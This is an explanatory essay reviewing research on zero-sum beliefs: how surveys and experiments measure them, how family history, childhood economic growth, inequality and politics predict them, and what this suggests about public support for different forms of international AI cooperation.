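# Zero-sum beliefs and public support for international AI cooperation

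## What zero-sum beliefs are and what AI cooperation could mean

A zero-sum belief is the belief that one party can gain only if another loses. The parties may be people, companies, ethnic groups or countries. Psychologists and economists study these beliefs partly because they correlate with people's views on trade, immigration and taxes, and partly because they can be wrong: people sometimes think someone must lose when everyone could gain. An American who thinks Chinese progress in artificial intelligence (AI) must mean a loss for the United States has a reason to distrust an agreement with China, while one who expects AI to make both countries richer has a reason to want it. Few experiments directly test whether talk of shared abundance increases support for international cooperation on AI. Most research on zero-sum beliefs concerns money, trade and relations between groups, so applying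 it to AI requires inference.

### The situation and the belief about it

The term "zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a zero-sum game, all players' gains and losses add up to zero, whatever they do. The table gives invented numbers for two countries, A and B, interested in the same ore. Each number is a country's gain or loss.

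| Situation | Change for A | Change for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum: A takes part of B's share of a fixed stock | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Positive-sum: A and B trade ore for machines | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Negative-sum: A seizes ore by force, and the fighting ruins some of it | +1 | −4 | −3 |

Strictly, "positive-sum" describes a whole situation rather than a single outcome. A situation is positive-sum if the parties together *can* end up with more than they began with, even if they don't. Some parties can also lose when the total is positive. If one gains 5 and another loses 1, the total is still +4. Similarly, an AI boom could make the world richer overall but leave some countries poorer.

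In the trade row, B makes an absolute gain because it has 1 more than before. Its relative gain is negative, because A has moved 2 further ahead. If both governments care only about the gap, A scores the trade as +2 and B scores it as −2, which makes it zero-sum. Any two-party situation becomes zero-sum when scored this way, because A's lead over B is always the exact opposite of B's lead over A. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) treats this rivalrous concern with relative payoffs as one possible meaning of zero-sum thinking. It pursues another, in which zero-sum thinkers leave the payoffs unchanged but choose differently, picking either the option with the least bad worst case (maximin) or the one that limits the opponent's best possible result (minimax). Information might correct the mistake of someone who thinks that trade makes B poorer, but someone who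 knows that B gains, and minds that A gains more, has no mistake to correct.

Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Zero-sum mindset and its discontents* that purely zero-sum situations are rare and tend to exist only when the situation is defined narrowly. A tennis match must have a loser, but both players get exercise, so a zero-sum belief can be true of the result without being true of everything the players gain from the game. In AI, two laboratories cannot run different programs on the same chip at full speed, but two countries can both use a medical discovery. Calling a belief "zero-sum" therefore does not mean that it is correct or incorrect.

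### A mindset, a belief about one subject, and competitiveness

Some people hold zero-sum beliefs about only one subject. In UBC Psychology's *New research*, an interview with the psychologists Patricia Andrews Fearon and Friedrich Götz, Götz imagines a person who thinks one country can prosper only through another's losses but that a spouse's promotion is good for the whole household. That person has a domain-specific zero-sum belief about foreign economic policy. A person with a zero-sum mindset assumes in nearly every part of life that one side can gain only if another loses.

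Zero-sum beliefs are different from competitiveness. A zero-sum belief is about how rewards are distributed, whereas competitiveness is a drive to succeed. A keen job applicant, for example, may know that the firm has several vacancies. Gates Cambridge's *What does it mean to see the world as a zero-sum competition?* (2024), which summarizes research on more than 10,000 people in six countries, reports that a zero-sum mindset predicts both cut-throat competition and anxious avoidance of competition, whereas competitive people do not usually avoid competing. Similarly, a citizen can want their country to lead in AI without believing that other countries must lose as a result.

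### How researchers measure the beliefs

Różycka-Tran, Boski and Wojciszke presented the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale in 2015, with data from 6,138 people in 37 countries. Respondents rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 7. One statement is that life is like tennis, where a person wins only if another loses, and another is that the wealth of a few comes at the expense of many others. *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game* (Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues, 2018) later used answers from 11,368 people in 43 countries, but all were college students, so the scores are a poor guide to whole nations. Some of the statements are also odd. In a generally friendly review, *Belief in a Zero-Sum Game by Różycka-Tran, Boski & Wojciszke*, Rudnev (2015) was surprised by one to the effect that people who do a lot for others lose by it. Someone could agree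 with that without having any view about whether resources are fixed.

A bigger problem is that three of the eight statements are about wealth. When Andrews Fearon and colleagues gave adapted versions of the statements to 821 US residents, people agreed much more with the wealth statements than with the general ones (Cohen's d of 0.83, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large). A model that treated the wealth and general statements as measuring two separate beliefs fitted the answers far better than a model with one belief. Różycka-Tran and colleagues treat all eight as measuring a single belief, but the split looks better supported, since Andrews Fearon and Götz, in *The Zero-Sum Mindset*, found it again in an Italian sample and in an archival dataset from 43 nations.

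Their own zero-sum mindset scale drops the wealth statements and keeps the other five, lightly reworded. Because some respondents agree with almost anything, it also adds two statements that express the opposite view, such as that one person can be winning without anyone else losing. Scores are fairly stable over time. When the researchers measured the same people twice, five days to nine months apart, agreement between the two scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

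The scale deliberately names no specific topic, so a high score is only indirect evidence of how someone sees China or AI. Its usual wording is also about individuals. US respondents saw somewhat more zero-sum conflict in a version about groups than with the usual wording, though the difference was not reliable in Italy or India. The group version is presumably better for questions about rival countries.

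A low score on a zero-sum scale does not necessarily mean that someone holds positive-sum beliefs. People can reject the idea that others' success harms them without thinking that it helps them, since they may see the two as unrelated. Andrews Fearon and Götz report that positive-sum statements, such as one that help for one person usually benefits others too, form a separate factor that is negatively correlated with the zero-sum one. An abundance framing, which presents AI or growth as creating so much that every party can be much better off, might therefore convince people that AI could enrich everyone but barely change their zero-sum beliefs. A study that measures only one of the two kinds of belief would not detect this.

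Economists have taken a different approach. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. Respondents rated four statements on a five-point scale: that noncitizens gain economically at citizens' expense, that when one country earns more from trade its partner earns less, and the same for ethnic groups and for income classes. Correlations between pairs of answers range from 0.29 to 0.57. The researchers combined the four answers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures the most variation in the answers. Here it captures a little over half, and a simple average gives nearly identical results.

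The index averages four subjects because political leanings affect the answers on each. Democrats gave more zero-sum answers on ethnicity, trade and income, and Republicans on citizenship. Averaging reduces this effect but hides a person's answers on each subject, so two people with the same middling score may disagree about trade, the only one of the four that concerns relations between countries. Andrews Fearon and Götz object that all four statements are about economics, so the index does not measure a general mindset. On wording alone they have a point, although it matters less when studying the economic side of AI. Another limit is that Chinoy and colleagues deliberately use "zero-sum" to cover negative-sum thinking as well. People picturing the first row of the table and people picturing the third would both agree that one side gains at the other's expense.

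The World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, measures zero-sum belief with a single question. Respondents place themselves on a scale from 1 to 10 between the view that people get rich only at others' expense and the view that wealth can grow to provide enough for all. The question's advantage is its reach, with about 192,000 answers from 72 countries. But when Chinoy and colleagues put it to 8,801 of their own respondents, it correlated with their index at only 0.18, which means the two measures share about 3 percent of their variation. They consider the question reasonable for worldwide comparisons, but it looks like a weak substitute for the longer index, at least for judging individuals. The scale also treats zero-sum and positive-sum views as opposites, although the evidence above suggests that people can accept both or neither. In one national file in the catalogue of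 the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), 12.6 percent of those who answered chose 5, which could mean they were torn, indifferent or convinced that both views are partly right.

None of these instruments mentions AI. The closest question is whether more innovation by one person or company means less for others, which is one of ten separate questions that Andrews Fearon and Götz wrote about particular domains.

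### Correlations, experiments, primes and frames

Suppose a survey finds that people with strong zero-sum beliefs are more hostile to an AI treaty. The beliefs may have caused the hostility. Dislike of the rival country may instead have come first, with the beliefs following as a justification, or a general distrust of strangers may cause both. Rudnev raised a version of this worry about the 2015 scale, noting that low trust could easily produce zero-sum belief rather than the reverse. Andrews Fearon and colleagues accept that causation may run in both directions.

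Statistical controls help rule out other explanations, but only those that researchers thought to measure and measured well. Chinoy and colleagues found that more zero-sum Americans favour more redistribution and tighter immigration rules, even after adjusting for trust, views on luck and effort, and several other beliefs. It also helps to measure beliefs before the behaviour they might explain. Andrews Fearon and Götz measured some people's zero-sum mindset in 2019 and their compliance with pandemic rules in 2020, so the pandemic cannot have produced the earlier scores, but some older trait could still have influenced both.

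A survey experiment gets around the problem by randomly giving people different texts or questions and comparing their answers. Andrews Fearon and Götz, for instance, had participants imagine a hard course in which a friend disappears before they can suggest studying together. In one version, the instructor grades on a curve, so one student's A leaves fewer for the others; in the other, everybody could get an A. Participants then rated whether the friend was avoiding them on purpose. Because chance decides who reads which version, a difference between the groups' average answers beyond what luck would produce must come from the text. But the researchers assigned the grading system, not the mindset, so a comparison between people with strong and weak mindsets is still a correlation, even inside an experiment.

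A prime is a short task that brings an idea to mind before people answer, such as writing about a deal that both sides profited from. Primes can also be accidental. Chinoy and colleagues worried that questions about grandparents' hardships might influence people's political answers, so they put the ancestry questions first for half the sample and last for the other half.

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a text presents a proposal, when the proposal itself stays the same. A text could present the same AI treaty with an abundance framing or with a race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. If the abundance text also adds new facts, for example about medicine, the experiment tests information as well as framing. The experiment also needs a comparison group that reads neither text. Without one, researchers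 couldn't tell whether a gap between the two groups arose because the abundance text raised support or because the race text lowered it, and they could miss a backfire, in which a message moves its audience in the opposite direction from the one intended.

Even a well-designed experiment can give misleading results. Andrews Fearon and Götz warn that telling people outright that life is not zero-sum could shift their scores simply because they can see what the researcher wants. Most surveys also record stated support, which people can express without giving anything up. Revealed support involves a real sacrifice, such as donating money. Chinoy and colleagues included donations and petitions in their survey and found that these actions correlated with what people had said. That is reassuring for their questions, but the same may not hold for questions about AI.

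### What people might be asked to support

"International cooperation on AI" can mean at least six things.

- Talks: officials meet and exchange views without binding themselves, as in the US-China AI dialogue of September 2026.
- Incident hotlines: governments keep a channel open for warning each other about accidents or explaining events that might look like an attack.
- Shared safety standards: countries agree on tests and safeguards, and each applies them to its own companies.
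- A treaty limiting development: governments promise not to build certain systems, or not before meeting agreed conditions, probably with inspections.
- A joint project: countries pool money, computers and researchers to build AI together.
- Sharing of benefits: countries that lead in AI give others access to it, or part of the income it brings.

People may support one of these forms of cooperation but not another, because each requires different sacrifices. A hotline leaves every country free to race. A joint project shares knowledge with a rival, which a treaty limiting development might not do. Sharing benefits requires no restraint, since a country could race to win and share the proceeds afterwards. Someone who believes AI will bring abundance might oppose a treaty for fear of delaying it. Someone who sees the economics of AI as strictly zero-sum can still want a hotline, because an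 accident could leave both countries worse off.

General survey questions don't distinguish between these forms of cooperation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, measures internationalism by asking, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems even if that means giving up some sovereignty. The item does not mention AI. Its sovereignty condition is also much more relevant to a treaty with inspections than to a hotline, so a respondent could give a low answer and still want a hotline to Beijing.

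## Who holds zero-sum beliefs and what predicts them

In 1965 George Foster, an anthropologist who worked in rural Mexico, argued that peasants saw the good things in life as existing in fixed amounts, so anyone who got ahead must have left someone else with less. He called this the "image of limited good". Sirola and Pitesa (2017), in *Economic downturns undermine workplace helping by promoting a zero-sum construal of success*, quote his view that a peasant who reasons this way is "usually very near the truth". In a village with no spare land and no new machinery, one family can farm more only if another farms less. But Foster also thought the belief could do harm, because people who hold it see little point in joining a cooperative project, even one that would benefit them.

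In *Zero-Sum Environments, the Evolution of Effort-Suppressing Beliefs, and Economic Development*, Bergeron, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) formally model how zero-sum environments produce beliefs that discourage effort, such as beliefs about envy and witchcraft. If this reasoning is right, people who have seen wealth grow should hold weaker zero-sum beliefs than people who have lived with scarcity or whose families suffered while others profited at their expense.

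### Family history in the United States

Chinoy and colleagues tested Foster's idea on modern Americans. Their four-question index runs from 0 (least zero-sum) to 1 (most). The average score was 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Respondents also reported where their parents and grandparents grew up, what work they did, how well off they were, and whether any of the family's ancestors had been enslaved.

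The table shows how far scores differed between groups after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, party, state and several other characteristics.

| Comparison | Difference in index | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Household income one step higher than parents' (five-step scale) | −0.022 | −0.10 |
| Immigrant, compared with people without recent immigrant ancestors | −0.041 | −0.19 |
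| Child of an immigrant, same comparison | −0.029 | −0.13 |
| Black, compared with White | +0.045 | +0.21 |
| Black respondents who report an enslaved ancestor, compared with other Black respondents | +0.020 | +0.10 |
| White respondents who report an enslaved ancestor, compared with other White respondents | +0.144 | +0.68 |

Chinoy and colleagues measured mobility by asking respondents to rate their household income relative to other families', from far below average to far above, and to do the same for the households in which they, their father and their father's father grew up. Upward moves by earlier generations mattered about as much as the respondent's own. Someone whose family had risen from the bottom of this scale to the top since the great-grandparents' time would score about 0.09 lower on zero-sum beliefs than someone whose family had not moved. However, families that had fallen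 were not reliably more zero-sum. This fits poorly with a simple scarcity theory, which would predict that downward mobility strengthens the belief, and the researchers leave the question to future work.

These ratings depend heavily on memory and family stories. Few people can know how their great-grandparents' income compared with the neighbours', and only 13,131 of the roughly 20,400 respondents gave enough answers to be included in the mobility analysis. A zero-sum outlook might also affect how people describe their family's past. As a check, the researchers replaced the income ratings with scores for the occupations that respondents reported, since occupations leave less room for interpretation. Upward mobility was still associated with lower zero-sum scores.

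Immigrants had the lowest average score, 0.47, compared with 0.52 for people whose families had been in the country for more than three generations. Immigrants who do well in the United States may learn from the experience that newcomers can prosper without making anyone poorer. But people who already believed this may have been more willing to move. Among grandchildren of immigrants, the difference disappears after the researchers' adjustments.

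The findings on slavery are the hardest to interpret. Slavery is about as zero-sum as an economic relationship can be, or worse than zero-sum, so Foster's idea predicts stronger zero-sum beliefs among descendants of enslaved people. Black respondents had the highest scores of any racial group. But 44 percent of them did not know whether they had enslaved ancestors, and the researchers counted those answers as "no", which could hide part of any real difference between descendants and others.

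The much larger gap among White respondents, 0.144, looks inflated. In later waves, the survey asked about six specific episodes, and 4.8 percent of respondents reported that the wartime internment of Japanese Americans applied to their own ancestors, although Americans with any Japanese ancestry make up less than 1 percent of the population. Some respondents were probably saying yes to nearly everything. Because agreeing with any of the four zero-sum statements raises the index, these people would also look very zero-sum, creating a link between the two answers unrelated to family history. Chinoy and colleagues report that their core results hold among the most attentive respondents and with wording designed to counter habitual agreement, so the direction of the finding may well be right.

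Evidence from census records depends less on memory, since respondents had to know only where they and their relatives grew up. Scores were higher among people from counties where enslaved people made up more of the population in 1860, even after adjustment for race and enslaved ancestry. The same was true of people from counties outside the South that received more White migrants from the South. These differences are small, though. Growing up in a county where half the population was enslaved in 1860, rather than none, was associated with a score about 0.017 higher, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

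Family history is a weak predictor of any one person's zero-sum beliefs. Even with all controls included, the mobility analysis accounts for at most 17 percent of the variation in scores.

### Age and growing up with growth

Younger Americans hold stronger zero-sum beliefs than older ones. The economist Stefanie Stantcheva, who researched the pattern, calls it "very stark" in Harvard Gazette's *Why are we so divided* (2024). YouGov's *Zero-Sum Thinking* (2025) reports the same pattern in an April 2025 poll of 1,134 US adult citizens, which used statements adapted from the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale. The table gives the percentage who agreed strongly or somewhat.

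| Statement, paraphrased | All | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65+ | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If one person gets richer, another gets poorer | 36 | 50 | 26 | 53 | 17 |
| Some people's successes are usually others' failures | 33 | 54 | 20 | 34 | 27 |
| Life is set up so that one person's gain is another's loss | 32 | 49 | 24 | 36 | 26 |
| Life is like tennis: you win only when others lose | 29 | 44 | 21 | 30 | 24 |
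| People who do much for others profit too | 80 | 80 | 86 | 85 | 83 |

The youngest group contains only 218 people, so its percentages could be off by several points, but gaps of more than 20 points on all four zero-sum statements are too large to dismiss. Yet young people were almost as likely as the oldest group to agree that helping others benefits the helper, so many of them evidently hold that belief while also believing that life has winners and losers.

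Chinoy and colleagues favour birth year as the explanation for this gap, though age itself could also explain it, since people in their twenties are competing for first jobs and homes that many older people already have. Their paper compares the scores of people born in different years with income growth during those people's first 20 years. It uses the incomes of the poorer half of Americans because gains at the very top distort the average. These incomes grew by 12 to 88 percent per decade before 1970, and changed by between −5 and 14 percent per decade afterwards. Zero-sum beliefs are stronger among people who grew up in the slower period.

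US data alone can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who grew up during the post-war boom is now old. The study therefore also uses one World Values Survey question about wealth, asked in 72 countries. Countries boomed and stagnated at different times, so people of the same age had different childhoods depending on where they lived. The growth analysis compares 91,029 respondents within the same country and survey wave, adjusting for age, gender and differences between birth years that all countries share. People who experienced faster growth in GDP per person during their first 20 years tended to hold weaker zero-sum beliefs later.

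The link between economic growth in a person's youth and their later zero-sum belief is statistically clear but small. On a scale from 0 to 1, each additional percentage point of annual growth is associated with a zero-sum score about 0.004 lower. In an economy growing by 5 percent a year, average income reaches roughly 2.7 times its starting level in 20 years. Someone who spent their first 20 years in that economy would later answer about 0.17 of a point less zero-sum on the survey's ten-point scale than someone raised in a stagnant one. The effect on people's general outlook could be larger, because a single survey question measures it only crudely.

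Researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up during economic booms, so they can't rule out other explanations. Generations that grew up with rapid growth often also had more schooling, more peace or a different kind of government, any of which might weaken zero-sum beliefs. The American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026) reports that the researchers attribute the US age gap to childhood growth rather than to age itself, but the researchers themselves write only that growth "may be" the reason. That caution seems right, because the worldwide link between childhood growth and zero-sum beliefs is too weak to explain gaps as wide as YouGov's on its own.

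### Why the belief fits neither left nor right

The belief that one group gains at another's expense can support some policies associated with the left and others associated with the right. For example, someone who thinks the rich gained their money at the expense of the poor has a reason to tax the rich, while someone who thinks immigrants gain at the expense of citizens has a reason to admit fewer immigrants.

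Chinoy and colleagues describe three motives that could connect zero-sum belief to these policies. People may want to correct a harm that one group does to another, object to money made unfairly, or want to protect their own group. The first two motives favour redistribution because the apparent victims are also the poorer side. The motives can conflict on immigration because a citizen may think that immigrants' gains cost citizens money and still sympathise with immigrants as the poorer group. This could explain why zero-sum belief predicts views on immigration less strongly than views on the other policies in the survey.

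Self-interest alone does not explain the pattern. Moving from the bottom of the zero-sum index to the top is associated with a rise in support for redistribution, on a 0-to-1 scale, of 0.13 among households with incomes below $25,000 and about 0.20 among those above $100,000, which would presumably pay more of the cost. Among people without recent immigrant ancestors, the corresponding rise in hostility to immigration is 0.17.

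These figures partly reflect overlap between the questions. When the researchers removed the zero-sum question closest to each policy, the three figures dropped to 0.04, 0.12 and 0.07. People's zero-sum beliefs about one subject therefore still help predict their views on another, but much of the predictive power comes from the question on the subject itself. This suggests that asking people directly whether China's progress in AI harms the United States would be much more informative than measuring their general zero-sum outlook.

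The index also helps explain divisions within parties. Democrats with the highest scores were more likely than other Democrats to want tighter immigration rules and to have voted for Donald Trump in 2016. High-scoring Republicans favoured redistribution more than other Republicans did. Republicans score lower on average, but the spread of scores is about the same in both parties, and many people in each are near the middle.

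In YouGov's poll, too, the gap between the parties depends on the question. Democrats were 36 percentage points more likely than Republicans to agree that when one person gets richer, another gets poorer, but only 6 points more likely to agree that life is like tennis, where one player wins only if the other loses. The World Values Survey's only zero-sum question is about wealth, which may partly explain why respondents around the world with stronger zero-sum beliefs place themselves further left. Even there, people at opposite ends of the zero-sum scale differ by less than half a point on a ten-point political scale.

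Davidai and Ongis (2019) argue in *The politics of zero-sum thinking* that people see a situation as zero-sum when doing so helps to defend their side. On their account, conservatives do this when someone challenges existing social arrangements, and liberals do it when those arrangements stay in place. In one test, 199 participants responded to statements either about wealth or about race and gender. More conservative participants gave less zero-sum answers about wealth (a correlation of −0.27) but more zero-sum answers about race and gender (0.61).

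Those topics differ in many ways, so the researchers also kept the topic the same and changed who was gaining. They asked 186 US-born citizens whether people get rich at others' expense, describing those people to some participants as "a few" and to others as immigrants. More conservative participants held weaker zero-sum beliefs about "a few" (−0.46) and stronger ones about immigrants (0.27). In another experiment, participants judged whether easier college admission for Black students makes it harder for White students to get in, or the reverse. More conservative participants gave more zero-sum answers when Black students were gaining (0.35) and less zero-sum answers when White students were.

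Random assignment of the questions shows that the link between ideology and zero-sum belief depends on who gains, but not why. People may adjust their beliefs to fit their politics, as Davidai and Ongis think, or liberals and conservatives may sincerely disagree about which groups exploit which. Either explanation suggests that Americans' answers about a Chinese gain from AI will depend partly on how they feel about China, whatever they think about gains in general.

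*Zero-sum social identity, not zero-sum economic beliefs, explain voting preference* links choice of candidate in the 2024 US presidential election to zero-sum beliefs about social groups rather than the economy. This is another reason to distinguish between zero-sum beliefs about different topics.

### Inequality, feeling left behind and bad economic news

Zero-sum beliefs can depend on how much inequality people see, which researchers can vary in an experiment, unlike childhood or ancestry. In an online experiment, 189 US residents read the salaries of 20 employees at an imaginary company. For one group, pay ranged from $38,000 to $350,000. For the others, it was nearly equal, either all high (at least $317,000) or all low (at most $43,000). Participants then rated statements such as "some workers' gains in the company mean losses for others." Zero-sum belief averaged 4.67 on a seven-point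 scale for the unequal company, compared with 2.96 for the equal, high-paying one and 3.29 for the equal, low-paying one.

This difference is very large, perhaps partly because of the questions. One statement, that for every rich employee there is usually another in financial hardship, comes close to describing the unequal salary list and would be strange to agree with about a firm where everyone earns over $300,000. Still, the pattern held for each statement separately and appeared again with more realistic material. Among 712 US residents, those who read an article about the gap between chief executives' pay and their workers' scored 5.02, compared with 4.58 for those who read about the popularity of printed books. The difference was similar among 493 people who read about US inequality, with scores of 4.94 when the US was compared with more equal countries and 4.46 when it was compared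 with less equal ones.

Competition may partly explain why perceived inequality can raise zero-sum belief. Participants thought people in an unequal company would compete more with each other, and a separate group expressed weaker zero-sum beliefs after reading that a company's employees did not value competition. Both effects were modest. All these experiments measured beliefs immediately after people read the text, so they show that perceived inequality can have this effect but not how long it lasts.

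Zero-sum beliefs also depend on personal relative deprivation, the feeling of being worse off than the people one compares oneself with. In *Personal relative deprivation and the belief that economic success is zero-sum* (2021), Ongis and Davidai report seven studies, one of which uses answers from more than 90,000 people in 60 countries, and find that this feeling fosters zero-sum belief regardless of household income, political ideology or perceived social class. Chun, Sherf and Slepian (2023) cite the same research for the finding that people hold stronger zero-sum beliefs after negative feedback on their accomplishments than after positive feedback. A well-paid engineer whose friends become much richer could therefore develop stronger zero-sum beliefs without losing any money. The same might happen to citizens of a country that grows richer from AI while a rival grows richer faster.

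Sirola and Pitesa combined economic records with survey answers from 59,694 people in 51 countries over 17 years, and found that zero-sum beliefs were stronger in worse economic periods. They then ran two experiments in which employees of US organisations read either that the economy was doing well or that a downturn was likely. Those who read that a downturn was likely became more zero-sum and less inclined to help coworkers, even though the researchers had chosen situations in which helping had no downside. In a further study, freelancers from 47 countries who thought their national economy was in a downturn also helped less. This last result is only a correlation, but it is based on actual help rather than stated intentions.

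The experiments come closest to testing whether reading about prosperity can change zero-sum beliefs. But they compared good news with bad news and had no neutral group, so the bad news may have caused the whole difference between the groups.

### Mistakes or lessons from experience?

Sahil Chinoy, the lead author of the US survey, objects to calling zero-sum belief a bias, which suggests that people who hold it have misunderstood how the world works. He told the American Economic Association that people have reasons for adopting the belief, and that "a bit more empathy would go a long way" compared with dismissing it as irrational. His argument is strongest for families whose ancestors lost what others gained. It also has some force for younger Americans, who grew up while incomes in the poorer half of the population barely rose. But if the rich gain and everyone else stays the same, the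 situation is still positive-sum. A person could reasonably conclude from those decades that growth does little for people like them, but not that the rich can gain only by making them poorer.

One of the inequality experiments tested how well zero-sum beliefs match the actual situation. The 388 participants read about a manager dividing $1,700 in bonuses between two employees. Some learned that the budget was fixed, so every extra dollar for one employee meant a dollar less for the other. Others learned that the manager could ask for more money. Zero-sum belief was much higher with the fixed budget (5.77 versus 4.24 on a seven-point scale), so participants did take the budget limit into account. But an unequal split of $1,425 and $275 also raised zero-sum belief compared with a nearly equal one, even when the budget was flexible (4.60 versus 3.88). The split does not determine whether more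 money is available, so this second effect looks like a mistake, though it was smaller than the effect of the budget.

Sirola and Pitesa accept that zero-sum belief is more accurate during a downturn, when the economy creates little new wealth. Their results allow a similar reading, in which people go wrong when they apply the same belief to a coworker they could help without losing anything. Chinoy and colleagues also accept that a belief can persist after the conditions that produced it have ended. Experience can make a belief reasonable without making it true of a new case. A worker who saw an employer prosper by cutting wages has good evidence about that employer but much weaker evidence about whether the United States and China could both gain from sharing a safety test.

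If zero-sum beliefs are often reasonable inferences from experience, telling people they are reasoning badly is unlikely to help much. Evidence that the situation has changed should work better. But where political loyalty drives the beliefs, as Davidai and Ongis suggest, even good evidence might not change people's minds.

### What childhood growth implies about promises of abundance

People who experienced more economic growth in childhood tend to hold weaker zero-sum beliefs, but this does not show that abundance framing, which emphasizes the prospect of enormous growth from AI, would have a similar effect. People in the World Values Survey had lived through up to 20 years of rising or stagnant incomes, whereas someone who reads about AI abundance receives a forecast, often from a company or government that wants their support. Chinoy and colleagues call it an open question whether shorter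 experiences within a person's own lifetime affect zero-sum beliefs.

The link is also too small to justify high expectations for an optimistic message. If growing up while average income nearly triples moves people by only a sixth of a point on a ten-point scale, one optimistic paragraph is unlikely to produce a larger lasting change. The inequality experiments show that short texts can have larger immediate effects, but those texts may work by reminding people of things they already believe. People have fewer existing beliefs that a forecast of unprecedented wealth could bring to mind.

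Economic growth from AI might eventually weaken zero-sum beliefs. But if these beliefs form in childhood, growth would mainly affect people who are still growing up, while today's adults will decide whether to support the first AI agreements. The effect would also depend on who receives the money. The US analysis used the incomes of the poorer half of the population, and both perceived inequality and the feeling of falling behind strengthen zero-sum beliefs. An AI boom that raised average income could make people more zero-sum if most of the gains went to a few companies or to one country.

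## How people come to see another country's gain as their own loss

An American who hears that China has grown richer must assume something more to conclude that the United States has become poorer, such as that the amount of wealth is fixed or that China took the money from American firms. People make similar assumptions even when no countries or rivals are involved, and some of the clearest experiments concern grades and shopping.

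### Grades, shirts and soy sauce

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Meegan used the name "zero-sum bias" for the mistake of seeing a situation as zero-sum when it isn't. *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023), a review of the field, describes students who saw the grades a class had received so far and predicted the next one. They predicted lower grades if many high ones had already gone to others. But unless the teacher grades on a curve, many high grades suggest a generous teacher, so the students should have predicted higher grades.

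Economists usually say that a voluntary exchange benefits both sides, because someone who pays $30 for a shirt presumably wants the shirt more than the money, and the shopkeeper wants the money more than the shirt. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, tested whether other people agree. Their 86 participants read about 12 exchanges: four purchases of goods, four purchases of services such as a haircut, and four swaps, such as soy sauce for vinegar. They rated each person in the exchange from −5 (worse off than before) to 5 (better off).

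Of these participants, 88 percent gave ratings that added up to zero or less for at least one of the 12 exchanges. But the average participant saw no overall gain in only 3.7 of the exchanges, and more than half of those were swaps. The table shows how participants judged the individual people involved.

| Person in the exchange | Better off | No change | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 61% | 7% | 32% |
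| Seller | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Either person in a swap | 45% | 41% | 14% |

The researchers later called this "win–win denial". The supplement to *Win–Win Denial* (2021) reports the results for each exchange. Participants saw the sale of a $33,000 car as the most lopsided. On average, they thought the dealer had gained 3.09 points and the buyer was almost exactly as well off as before.

One explanation is that people confuse wealth with money. A seller finishes with more cash and a buyer with less, so a person who counts only cash sees a winner and a loser. In a swap no cash moves, so nobody seems to gain. The pattern in the table fits this explanation well, but fits badly with the idea that human minds evolved for barter and struggle with currency, which predicts that swaps should look the most beneficial. In 1776 Adam Smith attacked the same confusion in the mercantilists, who thought of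 a nation's wealth as its stock of gold.

Participants might have taken "better off" to mean "richer in cash", so the researchers asked 85 other people how much each person had "benefited". This group thought fewer buyers had lost, but still thought buyers lost more often than sellers, in 15 percent of cases compared with 4 percent. The result for swaps is less convincing. Johnson and colleagues call it nonsensical to think that neither person gained, since both chose to trade. But one swap was a Burger King hamburger for a McDonald's hamburger, and rating the gain from that as zero doesn't seem like much of an error.

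The other explanation is that people forget to ask why anyone would make the exchange. In a further experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying only that the buyer had wanted the item. With that sentence, 39 percent of participants saw no overall gain in at least one exchange, compared with 88 percent without it. More specific reasons, such as the buyer loving a singer who had worn the same kind of shirt, worked about equally well (41 percent). Since nearly every buyer wants what they buy, the added sentence contained almost no information, so people apparently know that buyers have reasons but don't think of them unprompted.

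The drop is probably overstated, because it comes from comparing groups recruited for separate experiments. When the same people judged exchanges both with and without reasons, the effect was much smaller. Even with reasons, 60 percent or more of participants still thought that someone had failed to gain in at least one of the 12 exchanges.

Both mistakes could affect views of trade between countries. If people equate money with wealth, a country that imports more than it exports seems to lose, like the buyer of the car. Davidai and Tepper report that most people without a college degree see international trade as zero-sum, while fewer graduates do. They also cite a working paper in which this belief weakened after people considered trade's longer-term effects, such as foreign sellers investing their earnings back in the importing country.

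But the argument from voluntary exchange covers only the people who agree to the deal. When an American shop buys chairs from a Chinese factory, both presumably gain. A worker at an American chair factory had no say in the deal and may lose a job because of it. That worker can believe that China gained at their expense without confusing wealth with money or forgetting that the buyer and seller had reasons to trade.

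### Their gain hurts us, but ours helps everyone

*The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs* (Roberts and Davidai, 2022) reports seven studies in which people applied zero-sum thinking inconsistently, seeing their rivals' gains but not their own as coming at the other side's expense. Americans believed that the United States loses when China gains, but that American gains are good for the whole world, including China. Republicans and Democrats each thought that the other party's success benefits only that party's voters, while their own party's success benefits everybody. Negotiators and colleagues showed the same pattern.

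Tolkin (2022) argues that the two statements about China and America should be equivalent measures of seeing the relationship as zero-sum, and in a strictly zero-sum situation they are. But people may be thinking about how each country usually gets ahead. Someone who believes that China grows by copying American technology, and that America grows by inventing things that others can buy, could consistently accept one statement and reject the other, even if they are wrong about China.

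Other results from the same research suggest that the belief that another country's gain is one's own loss has more to do with self-protection than with economic theories. Americans were less inclined to think that China gains at the expense of countries in which Americans have no stake, although people with a general zero-sum mindset would be expected to see a loser there too. In both correlational studies and experiments, Roberts and Davidai found that feeling threatened strengthened people's belief that a rival gains at their expense, but had no effect on whether they believed their own gains harm the rival.

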